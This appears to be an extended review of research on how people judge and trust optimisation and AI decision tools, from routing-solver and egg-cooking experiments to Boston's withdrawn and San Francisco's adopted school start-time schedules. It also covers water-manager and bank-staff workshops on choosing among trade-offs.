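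People's opinions of the routes do not fully explain it either. With feedback on both solvers, only six people rated the poor solver's routes at least as highly as the good solver's, so at least seven people trusted the poor solver more even though they rated its routes lower.

The comments suggest that the line chart reassured participants. One found it convincing that the distance was "clearly dropping down". But the line can only go down, because the solver reports new routes only when they are shorter than the last ones. If one solver cuts the distance from 150 km to 100 km and another cuts it from 195 km to 130 km, both lines fall by a third, although the second solver's routes end up 30% longer. A falling line shows that a solver has improved on its first routes, but not how much shorter the routes could still be.

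The researchers had also adjusted the charts' axes so that every line had a similar slope and fell through about a third of the chart's height, because people in pilot tests were quick to judge a solver by the slope of its line. The study therefore doesn't show how people would react to charts with ordinary axes. Those charts might not be much better, since the steepest line may belong to the solver with the worst starting point.

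People also felt that they understood both solvers better when they saw the feedback, even though they became worse at telling the two apart. This is a reason to be careful with studies that judge an explanation by asking people whether they understood it.

Participants also rated the poor solver as less consistent than the good one, although its routes were always about 30% too long. Liu and colleagues suspect that people noticed only some of the bad routes and concluded that the solver was erratic.

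### Trying to beat the solver

The second study tested whether people judge a solver better when they can try to improve its plans. It added a medium solver, whose routes were 15% longer than the good solver's, and divided 30 people into three groups of ten:

- One group could only look at the routes.
- Another could drag a customer to a different place in the timetable, or to a different electrician, and immediately see the new distance.
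- The third could also press a button that found the shortest order for one electrician's visits.

The button does a limited re-optimisation. It keeps the customers the user chose for that electrician and solves only for their order. People who could make changes also had a bar chart showing the distance after each change. Red bars marked plans that broke a constraint, and clicking on a bar brought back an earlier plan. Everyone judged three solvers on six problems each, with up to five minutes per problem.

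All three groups trusted the poor solver less than the medium and good ones. Among people who could only look at the routes, trust in the good and medium solvers did not differ significantly, and five of the ten trusted the medium solver more. Both groups that could change the routes trusted the good solver more than the medium one on average, and nobody with the re-optimisation button trusted the medium solver more.

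The evidence for the button is stronger than the evidence for changing routes by hand. People with the button trusted the good solver more and the medium solver less than people who could only look, though both differences were only just significant. People who could change routes only by hand did not differ significantly from the looking-only group in their trust in any solver.

The table shows how many of the six plans from each solver people managed to improve, on average.

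| Solver | By hand | By hand and with the button |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | One reported case in the whole group |
| Medium (15% longer) | 2.4 | 3 |
| Poor (30% longer) | 3.6 | 5 |

A failed attempt to improve a plan is evidence that the solver is good. By hand, people improved 40% of the medium solver's plans and none of the good solver's. Suppose a user thinks a solver is equally likely to be good or medium, tries to improve one of its plans and fails. At these rates, an attempt would always fail with the good solver and would fail 60% of the time with the medium one, so the probability that the solver is good rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 62.5%. After failures on six separate problems it is 1 / (1 + 0.6⁶), or about 96%, if the attempts are independent. A single success is much stronger evidence that the solver is medium than a single failure is that it is good.

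Failing to improve a plan is stronger evidence of the solver's quality when the user is more skilled. Someone who would improve only 5% of the medium solver's plans learns almost nothing from failing once, since the probability that the solver is better than medium rises only from 50% to 51%. Re-optimisation makes the test stronger because it finds improvements that people miss.

Even so, the test covers only plans that are close to the original. A set of routes that no small change can shorten can still be much too long, if shortening it would mean moving several customers at once. One participant reported trusting a solver more after failing to beat it, "even though there might still exist better solutions".

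### Why the routing results may not carry over

Ten people per group is a small sample, and 47 of the 58 participants across the two studies were in their twenties. Participants also lost nothing by trusting a bad solver. Liu and colleagues accept that people may behave differently when a mistake would harm them, as it could harm a bus director.

Some of the benefit of being able to change the routes may have come from paying closer attention. Non-experts who could change the routes spent significantly longer judging them than non-experts who could only look at them. An experiment that made everyone spend the same amount of time judging the routes would help to separate the effect of interaction from the effect of attention.

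The problems were also small. With 15 customers, a person can try many of the sensible changes in five minutes. A timetable for a whole town has far more possible changes, so a user would probably miss more improvements, and failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the timetable is good.

The electricians' company had only one objective, which is the most important limit on applying the findings to multi-criteria models. Liu and colleagues think the method suits people who know the field and have a well-defined measure of success. They think it is less suitable for problems with several objectives, because users are unlikely to know enough to change a plan or compare two plans.

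In the bus network example, suppose a councillor adds some buses to Plan B, which costs £12m, has a mean wait of 14 minutes and emits 8 kilotonnes of CO₂. The new plan costs £13m, has a mean wait of 13 minutes and emits the same amount. With the model's original weights, cutting the mean wait by a minute is worth £0.42m, so spending another £1m to do it makes the plan worse. If the councillor thinks that minute is worth £1.5m, the new plan is an improvement. These judgements differ because the priorities differ, so the councillor's attempt doesn't show how well the solver searched.

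The councillor could count an attempt as a success only if the new plan dominates the old one. If the solver had proposed Plan E, and the councillor's changes led to Plan C, the solver would have failed to find a better plan. But such successes become rarer as objectives are added. Suppose a small change to a mediocre plan is equally likely to help or harm each objective, independently of the others. The chance that it helps every objective is one in two with a single objective, one in eight with three, and about one in a thousand with ten. People would nearly always fail to improve a mediocre plan with ten objectives, so their failure would be weak evidence that the plan is good.

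One way round this is to test a single objective at a time. The councillor could keep cost and emissions no higher than in Plan B and try only to shorten the wait. Success would again depend on one number, but the test would cover only that objective. Re-optimising, however often, would not show the councillor that the model ignores access to the hospital.

### Cancer specialists and automatic plans

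In prostate brachytherapy, a surgeon uses needles to implant tiny radioactive seeds to treat cancer. Planners must balance giving the prostate enough radiation against sparing the urethra and rectum. In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactive Optimisation and Visual Analytics*, Liu, Dwyer and colleagues interviewed seven radiation oncology professionals in each of two rounds and asked them to try a prototype planning tool.

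The first round concerned the standard treatment, which covers the whole prostate and which participants usually planned by hand. They had several objections to the solver's plans. All of them wanted the seeds to be symmetrical, partly for appearance and partly because surgeons can remember a symmetrical plan more easily and are less likely to make a mistake. The model allowed seeds only at grid points, whereas surgeons sometimes angle a needle to avoid an organ or the pelvis. Clinics also differ in their rules about dose and placement.

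These are mostly faults in the model's formulation that a better search would not have fixed. When the researchers changed the solver to produce more symmetrical plans, most people who saw one ranked it higher.

The second round was about focal therapy, a newer approach that aims the radiation at the areas most likely to contain tumour. Participants made a plan by hand, judged two automatic plans and used the tool to improve one. They also ranked the three ways of planning by how much they trusted each. The results also cover an eighth person, an oncologist on the research team who had piloted the interview.

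All eight participants trusted fully automatic planning least. One said, "Optimisation is like a black-box and I don't trust any black-box." By the end, four trusted interactive planning most and four trusted manual planning most. The four who favoured interactive planning had done so from the start, so using the tool did not lead anyone else to trust it most. Still, seven of the eight said they would prefer to plan interactively.

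Nobody used the tool's re-optimisation function, which let planners lock the seeds they were happy with while the solver rearranged the rest. Most said it would be useful, but it couldn't help them because they didn't try it. In the routing study, the re-optimisation button had the clearest effect on calibration.

The interviews do not show whether participants were right to put automatic planning last. They ranked one automatic plan about as highly as the plans they had made by hand, which might suggest that they were too harsh on the method. But they disliked the other automatic plan, which gave them some reason to be wary.

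Some participants also changed their minds about the treatment itself. At the start, five of the eight preferred to treat the whole prostate. By the end, three of those five had moved towards focal therapy, alone or in combination. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in trust. However, this kind of focal treatment had not yet been clinically tested, and several participants were unsure what an acceptable plan should look like. A planning tool that makes clinicians more comfortable with an unproven treatment could be causing over-trust.

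### Explanations that were always accurate

Early research on machine learning gave some hope that explanations would help people match their trust to a model's quality. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in which people trusted a bad classifier much less after seeing explanations of its predictions. Later results were less encouraging. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin that tested four types of explanation. None improved the match when participants knew little about the subject, and two helped slightly when they knew more.

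More recently, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, tested explanations with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. The program uses the results of earlier trials to estimate how well untested settings would work, tries a promising one and updates its estimates.

The researchers asked 213 people to soft-boil eggs in a simulated machine with six settings, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature. The program recommended nearly correct values for the settings. People had five attempts at each egg and learned after each one whether it was undercooked or overcooked. They cooked three eggs with only the recommendation, then three more with an explanation added. The explanation was a bar chart, a set of rules or a short text, and it showed which settings to adjust and which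 to leave alone. The rules and the text also gave a range of values for each setting to adjust.

With explanations, people succeeded with 54% of the eggs, compared with 29% before. Their average trust rose from 3.1 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The format made no significant difference to either result.

Practice may account for part of the improvement, because everyone cooked without explanations first. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs so that people could not reuse earlier answers, but participants could still have become better at using the controls and responding to the results. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much people improved from practice alone.

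The explanations also revealed part of the answer. For an ostrich egg, the explanation included an instruction to set the starting temperature between 32 and 34°C, on a slider that ran from 0 to 35. Misitano's XLEMOO uses similar ranges to describe good plans. The experiment is therefore some evidence that ranges can help people without training in optimisation find good settings, but weaker evidence that people benefit from knowing why a solver chose a plan.

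The study by Chakraborty and colleagues doesn't test calibration, because all of its explanations were accurate. The researchers report no sign of over-reliance, since many of the people who succeeded had also tried values outside the suggested ranges. But over-reliance means following bad advice, and these explanations contained none. To test calibration, the researchers would have had to give some people misleading ranges and see whether their trust fell.

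### Learning from results

People can also judge a system by what happens after they follow it. Ahn and colleagues compared this outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants. Participants predicted whether couples who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then saw an AI system's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors most affected the system's predictions, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each prediction what the couple had decided.

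The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI's prediction. Learning the outcomes increased trust by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations increased it by only about 0.1, and the effect was not reliable.

More trust did not bring an equal gain in accuracy. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced people's errors by 14.6% on average, and by 18.5% when they also learned the outcomes. This difference was statistically significant in only one of the two experiments.

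People can learn the wrong lesson from a single outcome. When people used an AI to help predict whether couples would have a second date, they relied on it less for the next couple if following it had made their prediction worse. The AI was more accurate than people on average, so this tended to make their later predictions worse. Even if an AI's estimates are perfect, about three in ten couples given a 70% chance of a second date will not have one.

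A later experiment came closer to optimisation. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked 609 people to run a bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day before knowing the demand. Most participants had a tool that recommended orders for 30 of the days. By the end, its recommendations were within about 3% of the best possible order. The table shows how people responded to different kinds of information about the tool.

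| Information about the tool | Recommendations followed | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General description only | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it makes its recommendations | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates them | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its total profit so far, beside the user's own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

Showing the tool's profit clearly increased trust, but the small rise in adherence could be due to chance. People who learned both why and how the tool worked followed it significantly less than those who were given only a general description. Altintas and colleagues think that people who could reproduce the calculation believed they could improve on it, much like the allocators at Tapestry. Only 8.5% of all participants earned more than the tool.

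The experiment also varied how predictable demand was, with some people facing steady demand of 450 to 550 loaves and others erratic demand of 50 to 950. Following every recommendation would have raised profits by about 3% when demand was steady and 27% when it was erratic. Yet people with erratic demand trusted the tool less, rating their trust at 3.82 out of 7, compared with 4.82 among those with steady demand. They still followed its recommendations more often, 48.3% of the time compared with 37.5%. Adherence was therefore higher where the tool was more useful, while stated trust was lower, so studies measuring only one or the other would have reached opposite conclusions.

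A running total is more informative than a single day's result because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over time. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people judged the tool by how closely each order matched that day's demand, although it was meant to maximise profit over many days. A delivery company that assigns orders every day could show separate running totals for cost and lateness.

A town redesigns its bus network too rarely to build up a record like this, but it can still compare the results of a redesign with the model's predictions. If the model predicts a mean wait of 14 minutes for Plan B and passengers wait 19 on average, its traffic or passenger estimates are probably wrong. Re-optimisation would not reveal this error, because it checks the search and not the data behind the plan.

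### When people correct the system

Users who re-optimise a plan are often correcting it as well as testing it, and correcting it may affect their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied this in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, using simulated systems whose accuracy was fixed at 80%.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that looked for faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. The researchers told some participants that the system was learning from their feedback, although it wasn't.

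People thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first, though nothing had changed. Those who redrew boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed than those who only marked results, possibly because correcting a mistake takes time and makes it easier to remember. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference.

According to the paper's abstract, giving feedback lowered trust on this kind of task. The same team found this effect in an earlier study, but in the expanded experiment the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly.

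Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified passages as coming from either a history or a computer science textbook. Some participants could edit the system's list of the five most relevant words, and which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion. This time people thought the system was becoming more accurate, though its accuracy again stayed at 80%.

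Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an obvious error draws attention to the system's faults, while adjusting a matter of opinion feels more like teaching the system to think as the user does. That may be right, but photographs and textbook passages also differ in other ways. People who gave the text system no feedback also thought it was improving, so giving feedback cannot fully explain that impression.

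A council planning a bus timetable might fix an objective error, such as a shift that no driver can legally work, and also express a preference by raising the weight on waiting time. If the same pattern holds, the council could trust the model less after fixing the shift and more after changing the weight, regardless of how good the plans were. People in the routing study could judge the solver more easily, because they saw the new distance after every change and knew whether they had beaten the solver.

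## What has happened when organisations used these tools for real decisions?

In 2017, Boston's school district used an optimisation model to draw up new school start times. Families, who unlike participants in the trust experiments would have had to live with the plan, objected so strongly that the district withdrew it within weeks. San Francisco's district changed its start times in 2021 with help from some of the researchers who had worked on Boston's plan. This time they gave officials a tool for exploring thousands of schedules, and the district kept the new times. The tool may have helped, but families also had to adjust much less under San Francisco's plan.

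### Boston's plan

Boston used to stagger its school hours so each bus could make several trips. Many high schools therefore started before 8 a.m., while some younger children finished after 4 p.m. The district also spent $120 million a year on buses for nearly 30,000 students. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, describes what happened next in two essays for The Regulatory Review, *Defining Equity in Algorithmic Change* and *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

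In 2017 the district held a contest for software to plan bus routes and start times, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. The objectives were to cut transport costs, start high schools later, send younger children home earlier, accommodate students with special needs, and share the popular start times more fairly between racial groups. Officials told the School Committee, which had to approve the plan, that these aims had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

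Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), a presentation to the Committee on 15 November, gave the reasons for a change and the results of a survey of parents and staff, in which the most popular start was between 8:00 and 8:30. It also mentioned a new tool that could show which combinations of start times were possible. Families never had a chance to try the model, according to Goodman, and the consultation had not made clear how their own schedules would change.

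Families saw the new time for each school after the Committee approved the policy. The changes would have affected 105 of 125 schools, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018). Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times* found that 17 schools would have opened at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later. Some younger children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30.

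According to the district's own analysis, the plan was fairer than the existing schedule. About 54% of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing schedule, 39% of white students started in that slot, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common.

More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and about 80 people testified against it. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan because it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reported. The district gave up as much as $15 million a year in savings.

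### Did parents object to the model or to the plan?

Many complaints were about how the new times would affect families. Parents said that young children would lose sleep and that an earlier finish would mean paying for after-school care. GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017) quotes a parent of five who could not afford that care: "So, who's going to pay for it?" Other parents worried that high school students would finish too late for jobs or activities. The plan was meant to help minority students, but two civil rights organisations opposed it because poorer households would find it hardest to adjust.

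Others objected to how the district had reached the decision. The petition, quoted in Boston Magazine's *City Councilors Criticize Changes to Boston Public School Start Times*, asked for changes "based on community input and not an MIT algorithm". In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS Start Time Process Showed Little Respect for Parents, Students*, campaigners complained about a lack of transparency. In the Dorchester Reporter's *The algorithm method is a problem*, a parent set aside the merits of the plan, called the process top-down and accused the district of largely ignoring its own survey.

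A parent at the Henderson school, which teaches disabled and non-disabled children together, asked whether anybody had thought of exempting it. Like the direct bus to the hospital, the school's special role may have been missing from the formulation.

The table sets out what might have met each objection.

| Objection | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Early starts cost sleep, and early finishes cost money | A different schedule, or free after-school places |
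| Poorer families have least room to adapt | An objective that limits disruption for them |
| The Henderson school should not have moved | A constraint that protects it |
| The district ignored its survey | Different priorities, or an account of how it used the answers |
| An algorithm made the decision | A chance to try the model, and officials who defend the choice as their own |

More openness could have met only the last two objections without changing the plan, since a parent who fully understood the model would still have had to get a five-year-old to school by 7:15.

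Boston's bus routes suggest that an opaque algorithm was not enough by itself to cause a revolt. The district kept the same team's routing software, which *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* credits with a 7% cut in the bus fleet in 2017, and few parents could have inspected that software either. The comparison is imperfect, because new routes probably disrupt a family's day less than a two-hour change in start time. The timing of the protests also supports this reading, since they grew after families learned the new times for their own schools.

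Some people close to the project put more weight on the process. Drossman and colleagues write that the Boston attempt failed because stakeholders felt excluded. Sébastien Martin, one of those colleagues, helped build the Boston model, so he knows the case first-hand but is not a neutral judge of whether the plan or its presentation was at fault. Joichi Ito, then an MIT professor, believed that people would have agreed the new schedule was better overall if they had understood its aims. He noted in MIT Media Lab's *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* that nearly all the protesters were white, in a school system where white families were about 15% of the total. But he also doubted that privileged families would voluntarily give up good start times. Better understanding would not have removed the civil rights groups' objection either.

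A visible model could have helped more by leading the district to change the plan before the vote. Goodman suggests a tool that would let a family change the result for one school and see the effect on the whole system. With this kind of contrastive explanation, a parent who asked why a school can't stay at 9:30 would learn which other schools would have to move and how much the buses would cost. The contest did not require such a tool, but with one, people might have discovered early that they valued stability more than officials had assumed. The district could then have chosen a less disruptive schedule, although Goodman points out that more stability would have meant less equity.

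Openness could also have made the dispute worse. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) called it "a fundamentally human conflict" and argued that the algorithm had made the choices stark. A chart showing that some families get a later start only because others get an earlier one may make both groups more determined.

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

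In December 2020 San Francisco's chief of school operations asked for help from Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston model as a doctoral student. A new California law required later starts for middle and high schools. Delarue built a tool for the district with Zhen Lian and Martin, which they describe in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2026). The two main objectives were to limit transport costs and disruption to families. Boston's officials had ranked limiting disruption below their other aims.

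The fullest public account comes from UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. The researchers replaced the detailed bus-routing calculation with a simpler estimate of transport costs. This cut the time to produce a schedule from about 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, officials could test 120 ideas in a one-hour meeting instead of two. In exchange, they accepted schedules that were, in Delarue's words, "good enough" but not necessarily the best.

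The researchers narrowed the options to a few thousand good schedules and put them into a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes to impose conditions, and the spreadsheet returned the best schedules that met them. The schedule the officials chose let many nearby elementary schools finish at the same time so teachers could attend training. Outside researchers might not have thought of that condition, but the people who ran the schools could see whether a schedule met it.

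Officials knew what they wanted but needed the researchers to solve the problem, and the researchers didn't know what officials wanted. Lian calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma in an earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. If every new request has to go to the researchers and back, each team spends much of its time waiting for the other. Delarue and colleagues use a mathematical model of the two teams to argue that making them less dependent on each other helps more than making either one faster, so they recommend better interactive tools over faster algorithms.

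It is less clear how much the public saw of the tools. Drossman and colleagues list parents and principals among the users, but *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (UVA Darden and INFORMS, 2025) describes the users as policymakers and district leaders. SFUSD's web page *School Start and End Times for 2021-22* explained why the district was making the changes and how it had chosen the times. If most parents saw only this page, they had an explanation of the decision but no way to explore the alternatives, and their situation was more like that of Boston's parents than the contrast between the two cities suggests.

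### What the two cities can and cannot show

Readers can compare the size of the changes using the district's press release (SFUSD, 2021). Its figures cover 127 schools, while Delarue and colleagues refer to 133.

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with a new start time | 105 of 125 (84%) | 79 of 127 (62%) |
| Largest changes | 22 schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
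| Limiting disruption | Ranked below other aims | A main objective |
| Time to produce a schedule | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Notice before the new times began | About nine months | About 12 weeks |

San Francisco's plan may have survived because its changes were smaller than Boston's, or because a legal deadline ruled out keeping the old times for many middle and high schools. The pandemic may also have helped, since it had already disrupted everyone's routine. San Francisco's schools had taught online for much of the previous year, and Delarue called the reopening an opportunity "to start with a clean slate". Longer notice cannot explain the plan's survival, because San Francisco's families had less notice than Boston's, at least counting from the press release.

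The tool may have helped officials find a schedule that saved money without moving many schools by two hours, because it showed how much disruption each option would cause. But Boston's model could also have produced a milder schedule if officials had asked for one. Without a similar city that used the same objectives but no interactive tool, nobody can say how much the spreadsheet helped beyond the change in priorities.

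The savings are uncertain too. Before the schools reopened, the district expected to save about $3 million a year, while Delarue and colleagues put the savings at more than $5 million. The district's figure was a forecast, which may explain part of the difference.

In spring 2022 the district surveyed families and staff at elementary schools and at schools that teach both elementary and middle grades. INFORMS says nearly 28,000 people were surveyed and a majority approved of the changes. Patel's student poster *Surprise?* (2023), which apparently analyses the same survey, reports 6,304 responses, so the larger figure may be the number of people invited. If so, fewer than a quarter replied. On a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the average was 3.26, slightly above neutral. African American respondents averaged 2.98 and Asian respondents 3.41.

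Satisfaction depended heavily on which start time parents got.

| Start time at the child's school | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parent's first choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

These parents had all been through the same process, yet those who got their last choice were more than two points less satisfied than those who got their first. This fits the view that Boston's families were reacting mainly to the plan's consequences. But the survey had no comparison group that received the same times from a process like Boston's, so it doesn't show that the process was unimportant. It also left out high schools, whose students' sleep was a main reason for the change.

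SFUSD (2022) announced that the new times would continue into the next school year, with three more schools moving to the 9:30 start. The district therefore kept its plan after using it, a stage Boston's plan never reached, but the schedule may have lasted either because people liked it or because another change would have been too much trouble.

### Water managers and bank staff

Two smaller studies looked more closely at what happens when professionals examine a Pareto front together. Water utilities face conflicting objectives, such as keeping supply reliable and limiting the cost of new infrastructure. In *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling (2019) held a workshop where managers worked directly with optimised trade-offs and discussed how their agencies might use them.

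The managers' preferences moved further apart as they received more information about the trade-offs. This can happen even when nobody is confused by the information. Two councillors might both favour Plan B when they know only its score, then disagree once they see that Plan C would lower emissions at a cost of £3m. The information would reveal a disagreement that already existed, and a council may be better off discovering it before the vote than after. The managers also needed clearer information about how the decisions they controlled affected performance. In the bus example, this would mean showing which route changes shorten the wait under Plan C, as well as the wait itself. The workshop did not commit any agency to a plan, so it shows how managers reacted to the trade-offs but not whether the tool improved water supplies.

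Van den Boogaard (2017), in *Supporting the Negotiated Selection of a Pareto Optimal Solution*, tried a similar approach on two internal processes at the Dutch bank ING, one at a service desk and one in a department that handles bankruptcies. The aims of making such processes faster, better and cheaper may conflict. The analyst and the people involved first agreed on a description of the problem. The analyst then built a simulation of the process, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for good ways to run it. Staff could send the model back for changes as their understanding of the problem developed.

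At the end, the group negotiated over the results using an interactive parallel coordinates plot, with decision variables on the left axes and objectives on the others. Participants could filter the plans on any axis, so they could choose a fast process and see the decisions behind it. This gave them some of what the Colorado managers had lacked.

Van den Boogaard concludes that the approach led participants to rate their own awareness higher, encouraged trust in the results and built support for the chosen plan. It could also help preferences converge sooner, the opposite of what happened in Colorado. The results are compatible because ING's staff were negotiating over a shared process in one company, while the water managers had no need to agree. Convergence is no better a sign of success than divergence, because a group can quickly agree on a poor plan.

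The study cannot show whether the added trust was deserved. ING's staff did not try the approach on a model known to be bad, and van den Boogaard did not compare their choice with one made in the usual way or follow it through to implementation. Better plans may also have existed, because van den Boogaard did not assess how well the evolutionary algorithm had searched, even though the thesis lists as a main finding that the approach leads only to Pareto optimal plans. Van den Boogaard proposes running the approach alongside a conventional project on the same process and comparing the two groups' results, which would answer some of these questions.

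### Do these tools reach decision-makers?

In all four cases, researchers worked closely with the organisation, but most towns redesigning a bus network would not have access to a team from MIT. Drossman and colleagues describe this kind of collaboration as costly and slow, and say that only organisations with enough resources can sustain it.

Software designed for decision-makers might fill the gap, but little of it fits how they work. Dimara, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers in organisations for *The Unmet Data Visualization Needs of Decision Makers within Organizations*. They found that decision-makers combine incomplete data with unwritten knowledge, and weigh analysts' recommendations against wider goals. The researchers saw a need for overviews of trade-offs, comparisons of scenarios, ways to question the data, and support for working with colleagues.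 They also called for flexible data input, which would let a bus director add information missing from the analyst's file.

A later review, *From Information to Choice* (2024) by Oral, Chawla and colleagues, examined published visualisation tools for decision-making. Most displayed the options and criteria well, but many limited how much users could change them, and few helped users express their preferences.

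The most recent study in this line of work, *Exploring Visualization Support for Early-Career Decision Making* (Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2026), is about individuals, not organisations. It covers students taking out loans and people looking for jobs, all with little experience of such decisions. Borrowers concentrated at first on whether they could afford the monthly repayments and overlooked longer-term consequences. Job seekers used yes-or-no filters, which can hide a compromise option, just as a strict limit on waiting time would hide Plan F.

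The researchers then gave participants prototype tables that let them sort, filter and score the alternatives. The tables led people to compare options more systematically and notice criteria they had neglected. Job seekers also had to assemble their own data, because no ready-made file contained everything they cared about. The study was exploratory, and participants explained their thinking to a researcher as they worked, which may have encouraged reflection regardless of the tables. A city official has colleagues and procedures to rely on, and much more experience than a first-time borrower. But both may learn what matters to them only after they start comparing options, and a fixed table makes it hard to act on what they learn.

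Oral and colleagues add that most existing tools for multi-criteria decisions are for experts in fields such as fisheries, flood management and traffic planning. Those experts may have no training in optimisation either, but a tool that suits a traffic planner may not suit the councillors who vote on the plan or the residents it affects.

### The analyst as intermediary

When decision-makers don't use the tool themselves, an analyst or an official chooses what they see. Even in San Francisco, officials could explore only the schedules the researchers had left in the spreadsheet. According to UVA Darden, the researchers reduced more than a septillion possible schedules (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to a few thousand. Nobody could have looked through them all, and most were presumably terrible. But if the simplified cost estimate had wrongly ruled out a good schedule, officials could not have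 found it using the spreadsheet's tick-boxes.

The presentation to the Boston School Committee shows how a summary can steer a decision without containing anything false. One slide, under a heading that it was impossible to make everyone happy, showed the preferences of 76 parents at a large elementary school, with a note that at least one parent liked each start time and at least one disliked it. The heading is true, but in a group of this size it would be true of almost any question. If only 5% of parents like a particular time, a random group of 76 has a 1 − 0.95⁷⁶, or about 98%, chance of including at least one of them. The slide therefore reveals little about whether some times were much more popular than others.

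The chart appeared beside a quotation from a parent who proposed to "take the parental preference piece largely off the table". Other slides included parents' complaints and the district-wide survey results, so the Committee saw more than one side. Officials also reported on a slide that they had engaged about 20,000 people. The figures listed there reach that total only if more than 10,000 website views are counted, and people who view a web page have not necessarily told the district anything.

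An intermediary can also affect how much people trust a model. At ING, the analyst helped to define the problem, built the simulation and guided staff through the process that ended in the negotiation. Staff who came to trust the results may have done so because they trusted a capable and attentive analyst. That can be reasonable if the analyst has checked the model carefully, but staff may then also trust a later model that nobody has checked.

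Analysts have to make selections, but they can make them easier to challenge. A transport officer who cuts 200 timetables to four could tell the council which rule removed the others, and let any councillor ask for the best timetable that meets a condition they set. Zara's managers could override a price they disliked, but Boston's parents could only accept the schedule or fight it. If the parents had been able to ask for the best schedule that moved no school by more than an hour, the district could have told them within the hour how much it would cost and which students would keep their early starts. The Committee could then have compared the two schedules before it voted.
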